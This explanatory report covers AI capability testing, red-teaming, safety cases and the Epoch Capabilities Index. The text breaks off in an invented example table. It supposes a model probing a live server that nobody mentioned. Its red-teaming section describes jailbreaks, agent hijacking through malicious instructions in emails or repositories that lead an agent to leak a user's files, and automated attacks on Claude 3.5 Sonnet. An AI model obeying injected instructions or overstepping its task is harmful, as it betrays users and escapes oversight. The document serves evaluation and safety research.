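# How Frontier AI Models Differ in Capability, and What Capability Tests and Red-Teaming Each Show

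## What it means to test what an AI model can do

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. "General-purpose" means a single model can write prose, answer questions about chemistry, produce software and, with the right tools, work through long tasks on a computer. In December 2026, the strongest models open to the public are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, are some months behind. They come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3.1 Pro.

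Developers train an AI model on enormous amounts of data rather than programming its abilities line by line, so they have to find out afterwards what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) says that new capabilities are often difficult to predict, even for developers. In a capability evaluation, testers give the model tasks under fair or generous conditions and measure how well it performs. In red-teaming, they try to make it fail or do things its developer has tried to prevent. Both kinds of test usually produce a percentage, so their results are easy to confuse.

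### Three questions about one model

Suppose someone gives a model the source code of a program and asks it to find the security flaws. The program's owner could use the list to repair the flaws, but an intruder could use it to break in.

A model's ability is what it can do at its best, with good tools and plenty of time, such as how many software flaws it can find. Its accessible ability is how much of that a determined outsider can still get after the developer has trained the model to refuse requests that look like preparation for a break-in. This depends on the attacker and the defences as well as on the model. A model's propensities are what it tends to do in ordinary use. For example, when a programmer has only asked it to tidy up a file, it may point out a flaw it comes across, say nothing about it, or start probing a live server that the programmer never mentioned.

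Capability, resistance to attackers and good behavior in ordinary use do not always go together. A very capable model may yield almost nothing to attackers and still overstep in ordinary use. The one firm link is that attackers cannot extract a skill the model lacks. They can, however, extract more of a skill than testers measured if the testers did a poor job of drawing it out.

Most of the literature uses two of these ideas, capabilities and propensities. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) treats them as separate subjects of safety assessment, and argues that propensities will matter more as limits on capability stop preventing dangerous behaviour.

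Propensity also has a different shape from ability, which Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put into mathematics. More ability never hurts, but a tendency can do harm in both directions. One of their examples is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, and $500 with a probability of 1%. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle offer is best. An over-cautious model takes the ten dollars, a reckless one gambles on the five hundred, and both get it wrong although the arithmetic is easy. The chance of success is then a product of two S-shaped curves:

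P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the strength of the model's tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of what the task tolerates, a sets how steeply success falls at those limits, and A scales the peak to 1. As u grows without bound, the right-hand curve approaches 1, leaving only the usual curve for ability, on which success always rises with θ.

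The researchers tested the idea with questions easy enough that lack of skill would not decide the outcome, and pushed six families of models towards one extreme or the other. Tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and tendencies and abilities together predicted it better than either alone. Flaw-finding plausibly also depends on a model's tendencies, because a model may report nothing if it is too reluctant to commit itself, or report flaws that do not exist if it is too ready to.

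### Benchmarks, profiles and settings

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models on the same test. For the running example, it might contain a hundred programs with known flaws and award a point for each flaw found. If those programs have leaked into a model's training data, the score partly measures memory, so some testers keep their tasks private (a held-out benchmark). Once many models score near the top, the benchmark is no longer useful for distinguishing between them. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be, in part because real work is messier than test tasks.

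An average score can also hide differences between models. Suppose model A finds 80% of the flaws in websites and 40% of those in operating systems, and model B does the reverse. Their capability profiles, meaning their patterns of strengths and weaknesses across kinds of task, are opposite, but both average 60% if the two kinds of task count equally. If the benchmark's makers draw three quarters of their tasks from websites, A scores 70% and B scores 50%, and A looks clearly better only because of the choice of tasks.

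Real capability profiles are more uneven than this. *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which one model studies another's answers on an existing benchmark, guesses where it is weak, and writes new questions to check each guess. The method found hundreds of kinds of task on which leading models of the time failed systematically, and a fixed benchmark would include such tasks only if its makers had thought of them. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini did poorly on legal questions with many hypotheticals, and GPT-4o confused historical law with current law.

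A test score describes a particular system under particular conditions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, ask testers to identify the system by name and version and to say whether anyone has trained it further for a particular purpose. They also ask testers to record the settings, the tools, the form of access, and the budget, which is often a limit on how much text the model may produce or how many queries it may make. A model that reads a program once and answers is working under different conditions from the same model with a scaffold, the software that lets it run the program, see it crash, and try new ideas for six hours. A result such as "the model found 60% of the flaws" is therefore incomplete without the settings, tools and budget.

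Elicitation is everything testers do to draw out a model's best performance, from better prompts to extra training. It makes models harder to compare. Testers can give two models identical tools and budgets, which may suit one better than the other, or they can tune the set-up for each, in which case the result partly measures the testers' skill and patience. Neither choice is neutral, so the most testers can do is disclose which one they made. Results also become outdated. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, notes that new agent software or new elicitation methods from third parties can let users bring out capabilities that did not appear in the original test.

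### Red-teaming and what it attacks

The term "red-teaming" comes from American military exercises of the Cold War, in which a "red team" played the adversary and looked for weaknesses in the other side's plans. Computer security specialists adopted the practice, and AI developers took it from them.

Red teams usually attack a set of safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that developers use to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. RUSI (2026), the British defence and security think tank, distinguishes between a model, which is the trained network, and a system, which is the product people use with the model built into it. Safeguards can be divided the same way. Model-level safeguards are part of the training, as when a developer teaches the model to refuse certain requests. System-level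 safeguards surround the model and include filters on inputs and outputs, identity checks, and bans for suspicious accounts. If an intruder wants a list of flaws in someone else's server, the model may therefore refuse to provide it, or a system-level safeguard may stop the intruder from reaching the model.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. It is universal if it works across many harmful requests, so an attacker can reuse it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measures resistance to jailbreaks separately from ordinary safety, because a system that refuses every plainly worded harmful request may still comply when a jailbreak is used. It measures the share of acceptable answers with and without jailbreaks and takes the difference.

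In agent hijacking, the user is the victim rather than the attacker, as in a jailbreak. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses "agent hijacking" for attacks that insert malicious instructions into data an AI agent may take in, such as an email, a website or a code repository. An agent checking a program for flaws on the user's behalf could then send the user's private files to a stranger.

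Red-teaming can be done by specialists, crowds or software. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes developers using both in-house and outside specialists before a release. A security expert can tell whether a flaw the model describes is real, but experts are few and have limited time. Crowds try a wider variety of attacks, and Bengio and colleagues mention a public effort that collected over 60,000 successful ones. In automated red-teaming, software carries out the attacks and commonly judges the results. This makes the process easy to repeat, but the judge can be wrong. Maple and colleagues found that theirs tended to mark safe answers as unsafe.

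The attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, depends on the attackers as much as on the model they target. Brown and colleagues used an automated method to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, to comply with 32% of 50 harmful requests. An earlier automated method had reached 12%. Bengio and colleagues list other factors that affect the result, including who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and whether the model has tools. They add that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low.

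### Two arguments for safety

A developer who wants to release a model can make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a particular use. Capability tests and red-teaming support different safety cases.

The inability argument is that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply it to cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start with the easiest ways a model could add to the danger, reasoning that a model that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. One example is a technical non-expert using the model to find flaws in critical infrastructure. Testers then need stand-in tasks, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to get past a program's defences to find hidden information. The claim holds if the model does not raise the non-expert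 to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the exercises resemble the real work, and the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's ability.

Goemans and colleagues phrase the claim as "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards", and the last four words decide which test will do. Take two models that an intruder asks for the flaws in a bank's software. One searches and finds nothing. The other declines. A score sheet shows zero for both, yet the model that declined may be an excellent flaw-finder, and anyone who gets round the refusal has all of its skill. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues complain that existing measures of propensity often confuse it with capability, or with refusal, and the mistake runs in the other direction too. Evidence of inability therefore has to come from a model that is really attempting the task, ideally a version that the developer has trained to answer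 every request. (Agreeing to help proves little either, since a compliant model can hand over a list of flaws that are not there.)

Even when a model tries its best and still fails a test for a dangerous capability, it must fall short by some margin to support the conclusion that it is safe, and a wider margin gives stronger support. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019 that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but notes that later advances in scaffolding could make a released system more dangerous than its tests suggested. The margin shrinks as models improve, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would have to rely on other arguments once their systems crossed dangerous thresholds. Developers had begun to do so for biological weapons by 2025, when, according to Bengio and colleagues, several added safeguards to new models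 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

In the safeguards argument, the developer accepts that the model has a dangerous ability but claims that attackers cannot get at it easily enough to matter. A capability test is only the starting point for this argument, which depends mainly on red-teaming. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one procedure for this red-teaming. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Each member of a red team tries to get the model to fulfil them, and graders score every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as good as the unprotected model's answer). This gives a curve for each attacker of requests fulfilled against hours spent. Account bans would keep interrupting the work, so a separate team measures how long it takes to get round a ban, and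 the developer adds that time to the attacker's hours. The combined curve estimates how much effort an attacker would need, and the developer can then ask whether a novice with less than $30,000 would make that effort.

This question is more useful than whether anyone got past the safeguards, because someone usually does. But the answer depends on assumptions that a red team cannot check by attacking harder: that its members are more competent than the novices they stand in for, that their requests resemble those of real attackers, and that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use. Because new attacks appear after release, Clymer and colleagues have the red team continue for as long as the product is available.

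In both arguments, a single success is strong evidence, whether a model finds a hard flaw or an attacker gets past a filter. But the case for safety depends on failed attempts, and how much those show depends on how hard the testers tried. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that established methods cannot give high-confidence assurances about a model's worst-case risks.

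The safeguards argument is even weaker for open-weight models. Anyone who has downloaded the parameters can run the model without the developer's filters or account bans, and can train away its refusals with modest effort. The developer cannot recall the copies. The model's capabilities without safeguards are therefore close to what an attacker will get.

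## The Epoch Capabilities Index: ranking models on one scale

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that gives each model a single number for its general ability. On this scale GPT-4, from March 2023, stands at about 126 and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, at 169. Hardly any benchmark could compare the two directly. The best models now score near the top on tests that suited GPT-4, and GPT-4 would score close to zero on the tests that still trouble GPT-6 Astra. Testers also tend to stop running old benchmarks once harder ones appear, so a table of models against benchmarks is mostly empty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out the method behind the index from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fill about a fifth of such a table. (Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the ranking, paid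 for the work and employs two of its authors.)

Exam boards face the same problem when students sit different papers, and the index uses their solution, item response theory. This is a latent ability model, a statistical model that infers ability and task difficulty together from scores. The ability is called latent because it can't be observed directly.

### Odds, curves and a worked example

Percentages are awkward for this purpose because a one-point gain means different things at different scores. Going from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors, while going from 50% to 51% cuts them by only 2%. Statisticians therefore often use odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A score of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 80% is 4 to 1, and 20% is 1 to 4. Odds have no upper limit, and their logarithm has no lower limit either. The logarithm is 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and −1.39 at 20%.

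Suppose the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line as ability rises. Drawn as a percentage, that line becomes an S-shaped logistic curve, which is flat near 0%, steepest at 50% and flat again near 100%. Ho and colleagues use this curve to predict the score of model m on benchmark b:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

The function σ is the same as in the formula for tendencies. C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α_b sets how quickly the score changes on either side of that point, and it depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If all the tasks are about equally hard, a model that can do one can do nearly all of them, and the slope is steep. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a gentle slope.

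The earlier flaw-finding example shows how the formula joins two benchmarks. Suppose an older model finds 80% of the flaws in an easy set of programs and 20% in a hard set. A newer model tries only the hard set and finds 50%. The formula can estimate what share it would have found in the easy set.

We assume for now that both slopes are 1. The older model's odds were 4 to 1 on the easy set and 1 to 4 on the hard set, so moving to the hard set divides any model's odds by 16. The newer model's odds were 1 to 1 on the hard set, so they should be 16 to 1 on the easy set, a score of 94%. If the easy set has a difficulty of 0 on the scale, the older model has a capability of 1.39, and the hard set and the newer model are both at 2.77.

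The older model is the only link between the two benchmarks, so an unlucky result for it would also shift the newer model's place. The answer also depends on the slopes. If the slope of the hard set were 2, the newer model would come out at 2.08 and its predicted score on the easy set would drop to 89%. Three scores are too few to determine the slopes, but they can be estimated from the results of many models tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues estimated 253 quantities from 1,324 scores by having a computer adjust all of them until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. They left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because it would have too few links to the rest.

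Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have different slopes but the same difficulty, 145.4 points on the current index. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model has to gain about 35 points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, it needs only about 13. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its own level more sharply, but it stops being useful sooner. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering). At that pace, the leading models would go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI in about a year and on WeirdML in about two and a half.

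### Where zero is

Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, because the differences between capabilities and difficulties stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope doesn't change the predictions either. Someone therefore has to choose where zero falls and how large one point is. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two values set the scale for all the other scores.

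Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though not necessarily equally useful. When the index began, Epoch AI found that a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, an evaluation group. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person.

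### The leading models

In late October 2026 Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave the following values.

| Model | Developer | Index value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 169 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 169 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 168 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 166 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | 166 |

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places.

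Three points separate the top and bottom of the table. At 14 points a year, that is about two and a half months of progress, a smaller gap than the ranking may suggest. Values can also move by that much without any change in the models themselves. In September, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* listed GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Both were two or three points higher a month later. Epoch AI estimates all model capabilities and benchmark difficulties jointly, so new results for one model can shift the values of others.

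The published intervals give a better idea of the uncertainty. The current version of the index uses a Bayesian model, which produces many plausible sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes instead of a single best set. Each model's value is its average over those sets, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. In a version that ran to August 2026, Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 (interval 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1 (158.7 to 164.4). The gap between the two models was about a quarter of the width of either interval.

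However, overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are tied. Each interval shows the uncertainty in a model's distance from the two anchors, and the leading models share part of that uncertainty. If the scale above 150 is stretched slightly too far, all their scores are too high. It is better to count how often one model scores higher than the other across the plausible sets. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives direct comparison between models as one reason for the change of method.

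The index takes a model's best score on each benchmark, so a single value can combine a high reasoning effort on one test with a lower effort on another. This is reasonable for measuring what a model can do at its best, but a user who uses one setting throughout may see weaker performance.

### How well one number predicts scores

A single number per model predicts individual benchmark scores fairly well, which it would not do if models differed mainly in their profiles. Ho and colleagues measured this with R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. It averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The fit used these same scores, so the figures somewhat overstate how well the number predicts.

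Time horizons offer a more independent check. The researchers fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both measures, and kept the rest for validation. They report an R² of 0.85. The median was 0.62 among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data to do the same. A few benchmarks had a higher R² than 0.85, but none of those had data for more than 13 models.

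Benchmarks also rank models in similar orders. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for two in different categories. (The analysis notes swap the last two figures, but only the order given here fits their statement that correlations are "nearly as high" across categories as within them.) So a model's rank in coding predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as another mathematics test would.

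Much of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. METR's results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would put those two in the same order. Rankings can differ more when a benchmark covers only recent models. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common. The correlations are good evidence that one number can track progress over several years, but weaker evidence that it can rank two flagship models from the same autumn, which is the comparison a buyer usually wants.

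On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic had put more effort into code and Google DeepMind more into images.

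Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* turns such misses into separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For mathematics and software, the method keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in that field. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160, but less well on other tasks. The scores cannot show whether mathematics is advancing faster than software, because the method scales every field to rise at the same overall pace.

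Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Claude lean towards software on this measure, although the shortfall in mathematics had shrunk to less than a point by Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Lee found the opposite lean in GPT-6 Astra, the overall leader. It set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering, which many people buy these models for, it scored 164 to Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

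Mantell and Stewart give the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, a cybersecurity score of 160. The best closed models scored 171, up from about 160 six or seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the cybersecurity scores are based on only a few tests. The true gap may be wider than the scores suggest, because Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks.

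No amount of statistics can add what the benchmarks leave out. Ho and colleagues note that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that the method would count a benchmark twice if its makers split it into two similar halves. The choice of tasks therefore still affects the ranking, as it did for the two models that were good at websites and operating systems. (CAISI, the US government's testing centre, builds a scale of the same kind from its own choice of tests.)

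A high index value doesn't guarantee usable work either. In October 2026, Epoch's staff gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. Mantell and Stewart report that the models did best at well-defined coding and data analysis and fell short on tasks that required broader judgment, such as designing an informative experiment. None could reliably meet the organisation's standards. Hong tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none met the standard for an employee.

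### Principal components and "Claudiness"

Principal component analysis can show how many dimensions seem necessary to describe the scores because, unlike the formula, it doesn't assume from the start that there is only one ability.

A chart can show each model as a dot, with its score on one benchmark along the bottom and its score on another up the side. If models that do well on one also do well on the other, the dots form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest. A model's position in that direction is a weighted sum of its two scores, and it captures more of the variance, or spread, than any other single number could. The second component is at right angles to the first and captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. The procedure is the same with thirty benchmarks, except that the cloud has thirty dimensions.

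Greg Burnham, Epoch AI's head of benchmarks, did this analysis in late 2025 for *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The first component accounted for about half the variance. The benchmarks that counted most towards it all had similar, positive weights, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A model can therefore score higher on this component by improving at almost anything, as one would expect of a general ability.

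Burnham compared the sizes of the other components with those from random data of the same shape to find out which were real. The second was borderline and the rest looked like noise. The second component gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or works as an agent, such as OSWorld and The Agent Company, and negative weights to video, visual physics and advanced mathematics. Burnham named this combination "Claudiness" after a colleague looked at it and said "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, from Sonnet 3.5 to Opus 4, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

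This result is borderline, and its appealing interpretation is a reason for some suspicion. Many scores were missing, and Burnham filled the gaps with values from the five most similar models. This can make models look more alike than they are and may have enlarged the first component. Still, the name "Claudiness" has support beyond these statistics. The misses on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench fit the same pattern, and the lean towards software was still there in 2026. The weakness in mathematics is fading, so the name may describe what Anthropic was working on in 2024 and 2025 better than any permanent trait of Claude.

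### One deep ability, or everything at once

Burnham offers two explanations for why one component accounts for so much of the variance. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, and doing so makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and improving each takes its own work. The scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities, so developers work on all of them.

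The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played better than any human and could do nothing else. Developers trained early language models only to predict the next word of web text, but the models overtook specialised programs on one language task after another.

Benchmark scores would look much the same whichever view is correct, so more scores of the usual kind will not show which one is. Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries is stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to pay for each field separately if skill carried over freely. This is still not decisive, because training in one field might be worth paying for even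 if it carried over very well to others.

Burnham suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure none of it has leaked into training data, and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. It would favour a deep ability if models with a high general score also did well on the benchmark, and the contingent view if their ranks looked arbitrary. However, outsiders do not know what is in the training data, so they cannot tell what is unusual for a model. Burnham also suspects that tests top models do badly on attract more attention than tests they do well on, which would bias the evidence towards the contingent view.

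A recent video game experiment comes close to this test. Mantell and Stewart describe a benchmark in which models play Slay the Spire, a nearly ten-year-old strategy game that people have written about at length. To check whether models were relying on what they had read, the researchers also tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games in the original and 35% in the sequel, where the hardest setting is easier. Knowledge of the old game evidently does not explain all of its skill. But a sequel is not very unusual, and practice on other games could have helped.

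Developers could run a cleaner experiment than any outsider by giving a model extra training in only one field, then measuring its scores in all the others. Those scores should rise too in a deep world, but stay roughly the same in a contingent one.

The answer affects how to read the index. If there is one deep ability, a model three points ahead should tend to be ahead on untested tasks too. If there are many separate abilities, the three-point lead reflects an average across those developers chose to work on, and is weak evidence about tasks they didn't have in mind. Burnham adds that in this second, contingent world, progress would last only while developers could pay for every improvement.

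### Four scales instead of one, with people on them

A single scale works less well when it includes people as well as models. Most people score nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but little better than chance on GPQA, while many models do the reverse. Wherever the scale places an ordinary person relative to those models, the order will be wrong for one of the two benchmarks.

In September 2026 a group of researchers published an extension of the index with four scales, or axes, instead of one. It includes nine tiers of human test-takers, from the average person to committees of experts. Each test-taker has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and each benchmark b gives them weights of its own, a₁ to a₄:

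expected score = g_b + (1 − g_b) · σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d_b)

Here d_b is the difficulty, and g_b is the score expected from guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options per question. Because the formula adds the abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. That is questionable for a task that requires skill in both image understanding and programming. The researchers also tried multiplying the abilities, so that a model would need all of them, but the computation never converged.

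Repeated runs of the additive version also disagreed, producing two different sets of axes. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, or about six per test-taker, and many different arrangements of abilities and weights fit those scores equally well. They added two assumptions. The first is a strict ordering of people, in which a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything, and a committee is at least as good as one of its members. The second is a weaker assumption, which the data can outweigh, that each new release in a family of models improves on the last, by more if more time has passed. The first assumption alone was not enough, but with both, all the runs found the same four axes. With three axes, the runs still disagreed.

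The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Leading models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT (abstract and visual puzzles) | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry and biology questions from WMDP, GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human tier |
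| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro (long practical tasks) | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other older tests | Below people, but no leading model has taken the defining tests |

The four axes predict scores much better than one. The researchers compared the versions by leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates how well each would predict a score it had not seen. Four axes beat one by about 1,000 points (±33) on the test's own scale, and the two assumptions accounted for a gain of about 107 (±18). Some of the 1,000-point margin probably comes from having people in the data rather than from differences among the models, since a single scale cannot fit people and models together.

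The models' lead over human experts in science is large. On WMDP's chemistry questions, the best model scored 81% and domain experts 43%. On GPQA Diamond, the figures were 95% and 81%. But the lead is weak evidence of professional skill, because every model since 2023 is above the human tiers on the science axis, including models that could not have done a chemist's job. The tests reward recall across a whole field, and a specialist in one area of chemistry has forgotten or never learned most of the rest. The human lead on the older question-answering tests is even less informative, because the eight benchmarks that define that axis most clearly were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier.

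The comparisons on the other two axes are closer and less certain. On fluid intelligence, the best models were above the average person in six of the ten runs and still below in the other four. Those four runs also put the human tiers much lower on the agentic axis, so that models would soon pass all of them. In the other six, models would pass expert committees in mid-2027. Both sets of runs fit the known scores equally well. The human tiers on the agentic axis are based on a handful of measurements, so testing more people on long practical tasks would do more to settle the question than testing more models.

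## Twelve benchmarks on one leaderboard: one ability or several?

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, runs every model on its leaderboard itself, using the same software and benchmarks, so its scores are easier to compare than scores gathered from many places. Besides tests of science and general knowledge, the leaderboard includes benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as dealing with a bank's customers. A company choosing a model might assume that these work benchmarks measure a separate skill, which a model could lack despite excellent scores on the science and knowledge tests. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether the scores support that assumption.

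The issue is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is named for. If a benchmark of office work ranks models in exactly the same order as a physics quiz, it adds no information about how they rank. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks, only 53% of which came with any evidence of construct validity.

### The scores and the plan

Zhu copied the public leaderboard on 6 July 2026. It listed 548 configurations, each one model at one setting, such as a level of reasoning effort. Zhu kept benchmarks with at least 60 scores, and configurations with scores on at least eight of those benchmarks. This left 421 configurations and twelve benchmarks, not counting one that uses images. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had all twelve scores. So few did because Artificial Analysis had run three of the four benchmarks that imitate paid work, which Zhu calls economic,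 on at most 121 configurations each.

In GDPval, one of the four, judges compare two models' answers to the same professional task. In Terminal-Bench v2.1, an agent carries out jobs by typing commands into a computer. In τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, an agent must follow company policy while helping a simulated customer. The other eight benchmarks cover science, general knowledge, difficult coding, long documents and following instructions.

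Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their pass marks before looking at any scores, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. File records date the plan to 59 minutes before the leaderboard was copied, but Zhu deposited the plan publicly only later, so readers have to trust those records. The paper lists six departures from the plan and reports that two predictions failed.

### Factor analysis and how to count factors

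In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed a single general ability to explain it. Researchers now look for the same pattern in AI models with factor analysis, a relative of the principal component analysis that turned up "Claudiness". With one factor, the equation is

z_b = λ_b · f + e_b

Here z_b is a model's score on benchmark b, measured as a distance from the average, and f is the model's position on the factor. The loading λ_b is how strongly the benchmark depends on the factor, and e_b is everything specific to that benchmark, including luck. Principal components describe all the variance in the scores, including what is specific to each benchmark, while factors need to explain only the common variance, the part that benchmarks share.

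If a coding benchmark has a loading of 0.9 on a factor, a science benchmark has a loading of 0.8, and they have only that factor in common, their correlation should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Likewise, two coding benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 should have a correlation of 0.81. If their observed correlation is 0.95, they share something else, which a second factor could account for. A general factor is one on which nearly every benchmark has a sizeable positive loading.

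Adding factors always improves the fit, so researchers need a rule for when to stop. Zhu used parallel analysis, which compares the real scores with random numbers, much as Burnham did with principal components. Each of the twelve benchmarks contributes one unit of variance, and a factor's eigenvalue is the number of those units it captures. If the benchmarks had nothing in common and the table had infinitely many rows, every eigenvalue would be 1. In a short table, some exceed 1 by chance. A computer therefore fills many tables of 96 rows and 12 columns with random numbers and records their eigenvalues. A factor from the real scores counts only if its eigenvalue is higher than the eigenvalue of the same rank in 95% of the random tables.

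The first eigenvalue was 9.53, above the threshold of 1.79 from the random tables. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so Zhu kept one factor. This result is expected, because the raw scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79.

A single factor accounts for all the common variance by definition, so Zhu also fitted three factors to see how far the first one dominates. The squared loadings of the three factors sum to 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, so the first factor's share is 7.79 / 10.45, or 74.5%. It is much more certain that the first factor dominates than how large its share is, because the share depends a good deal on how the data are prepared. It rises to 90% with one configuration per model, and to 94.5% with ranks in place of scores.

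### Mixing old and new models

As with the Epoch index, much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. The invented scores in this table show how this comparison alone can produce a general factor.

| Model | Year | Coding | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| B | 2024 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 2024 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| D | 2026 | 70 | 90 | 80 |
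| E | 2026 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| F | 2026 | 90 | 70 | 80 |

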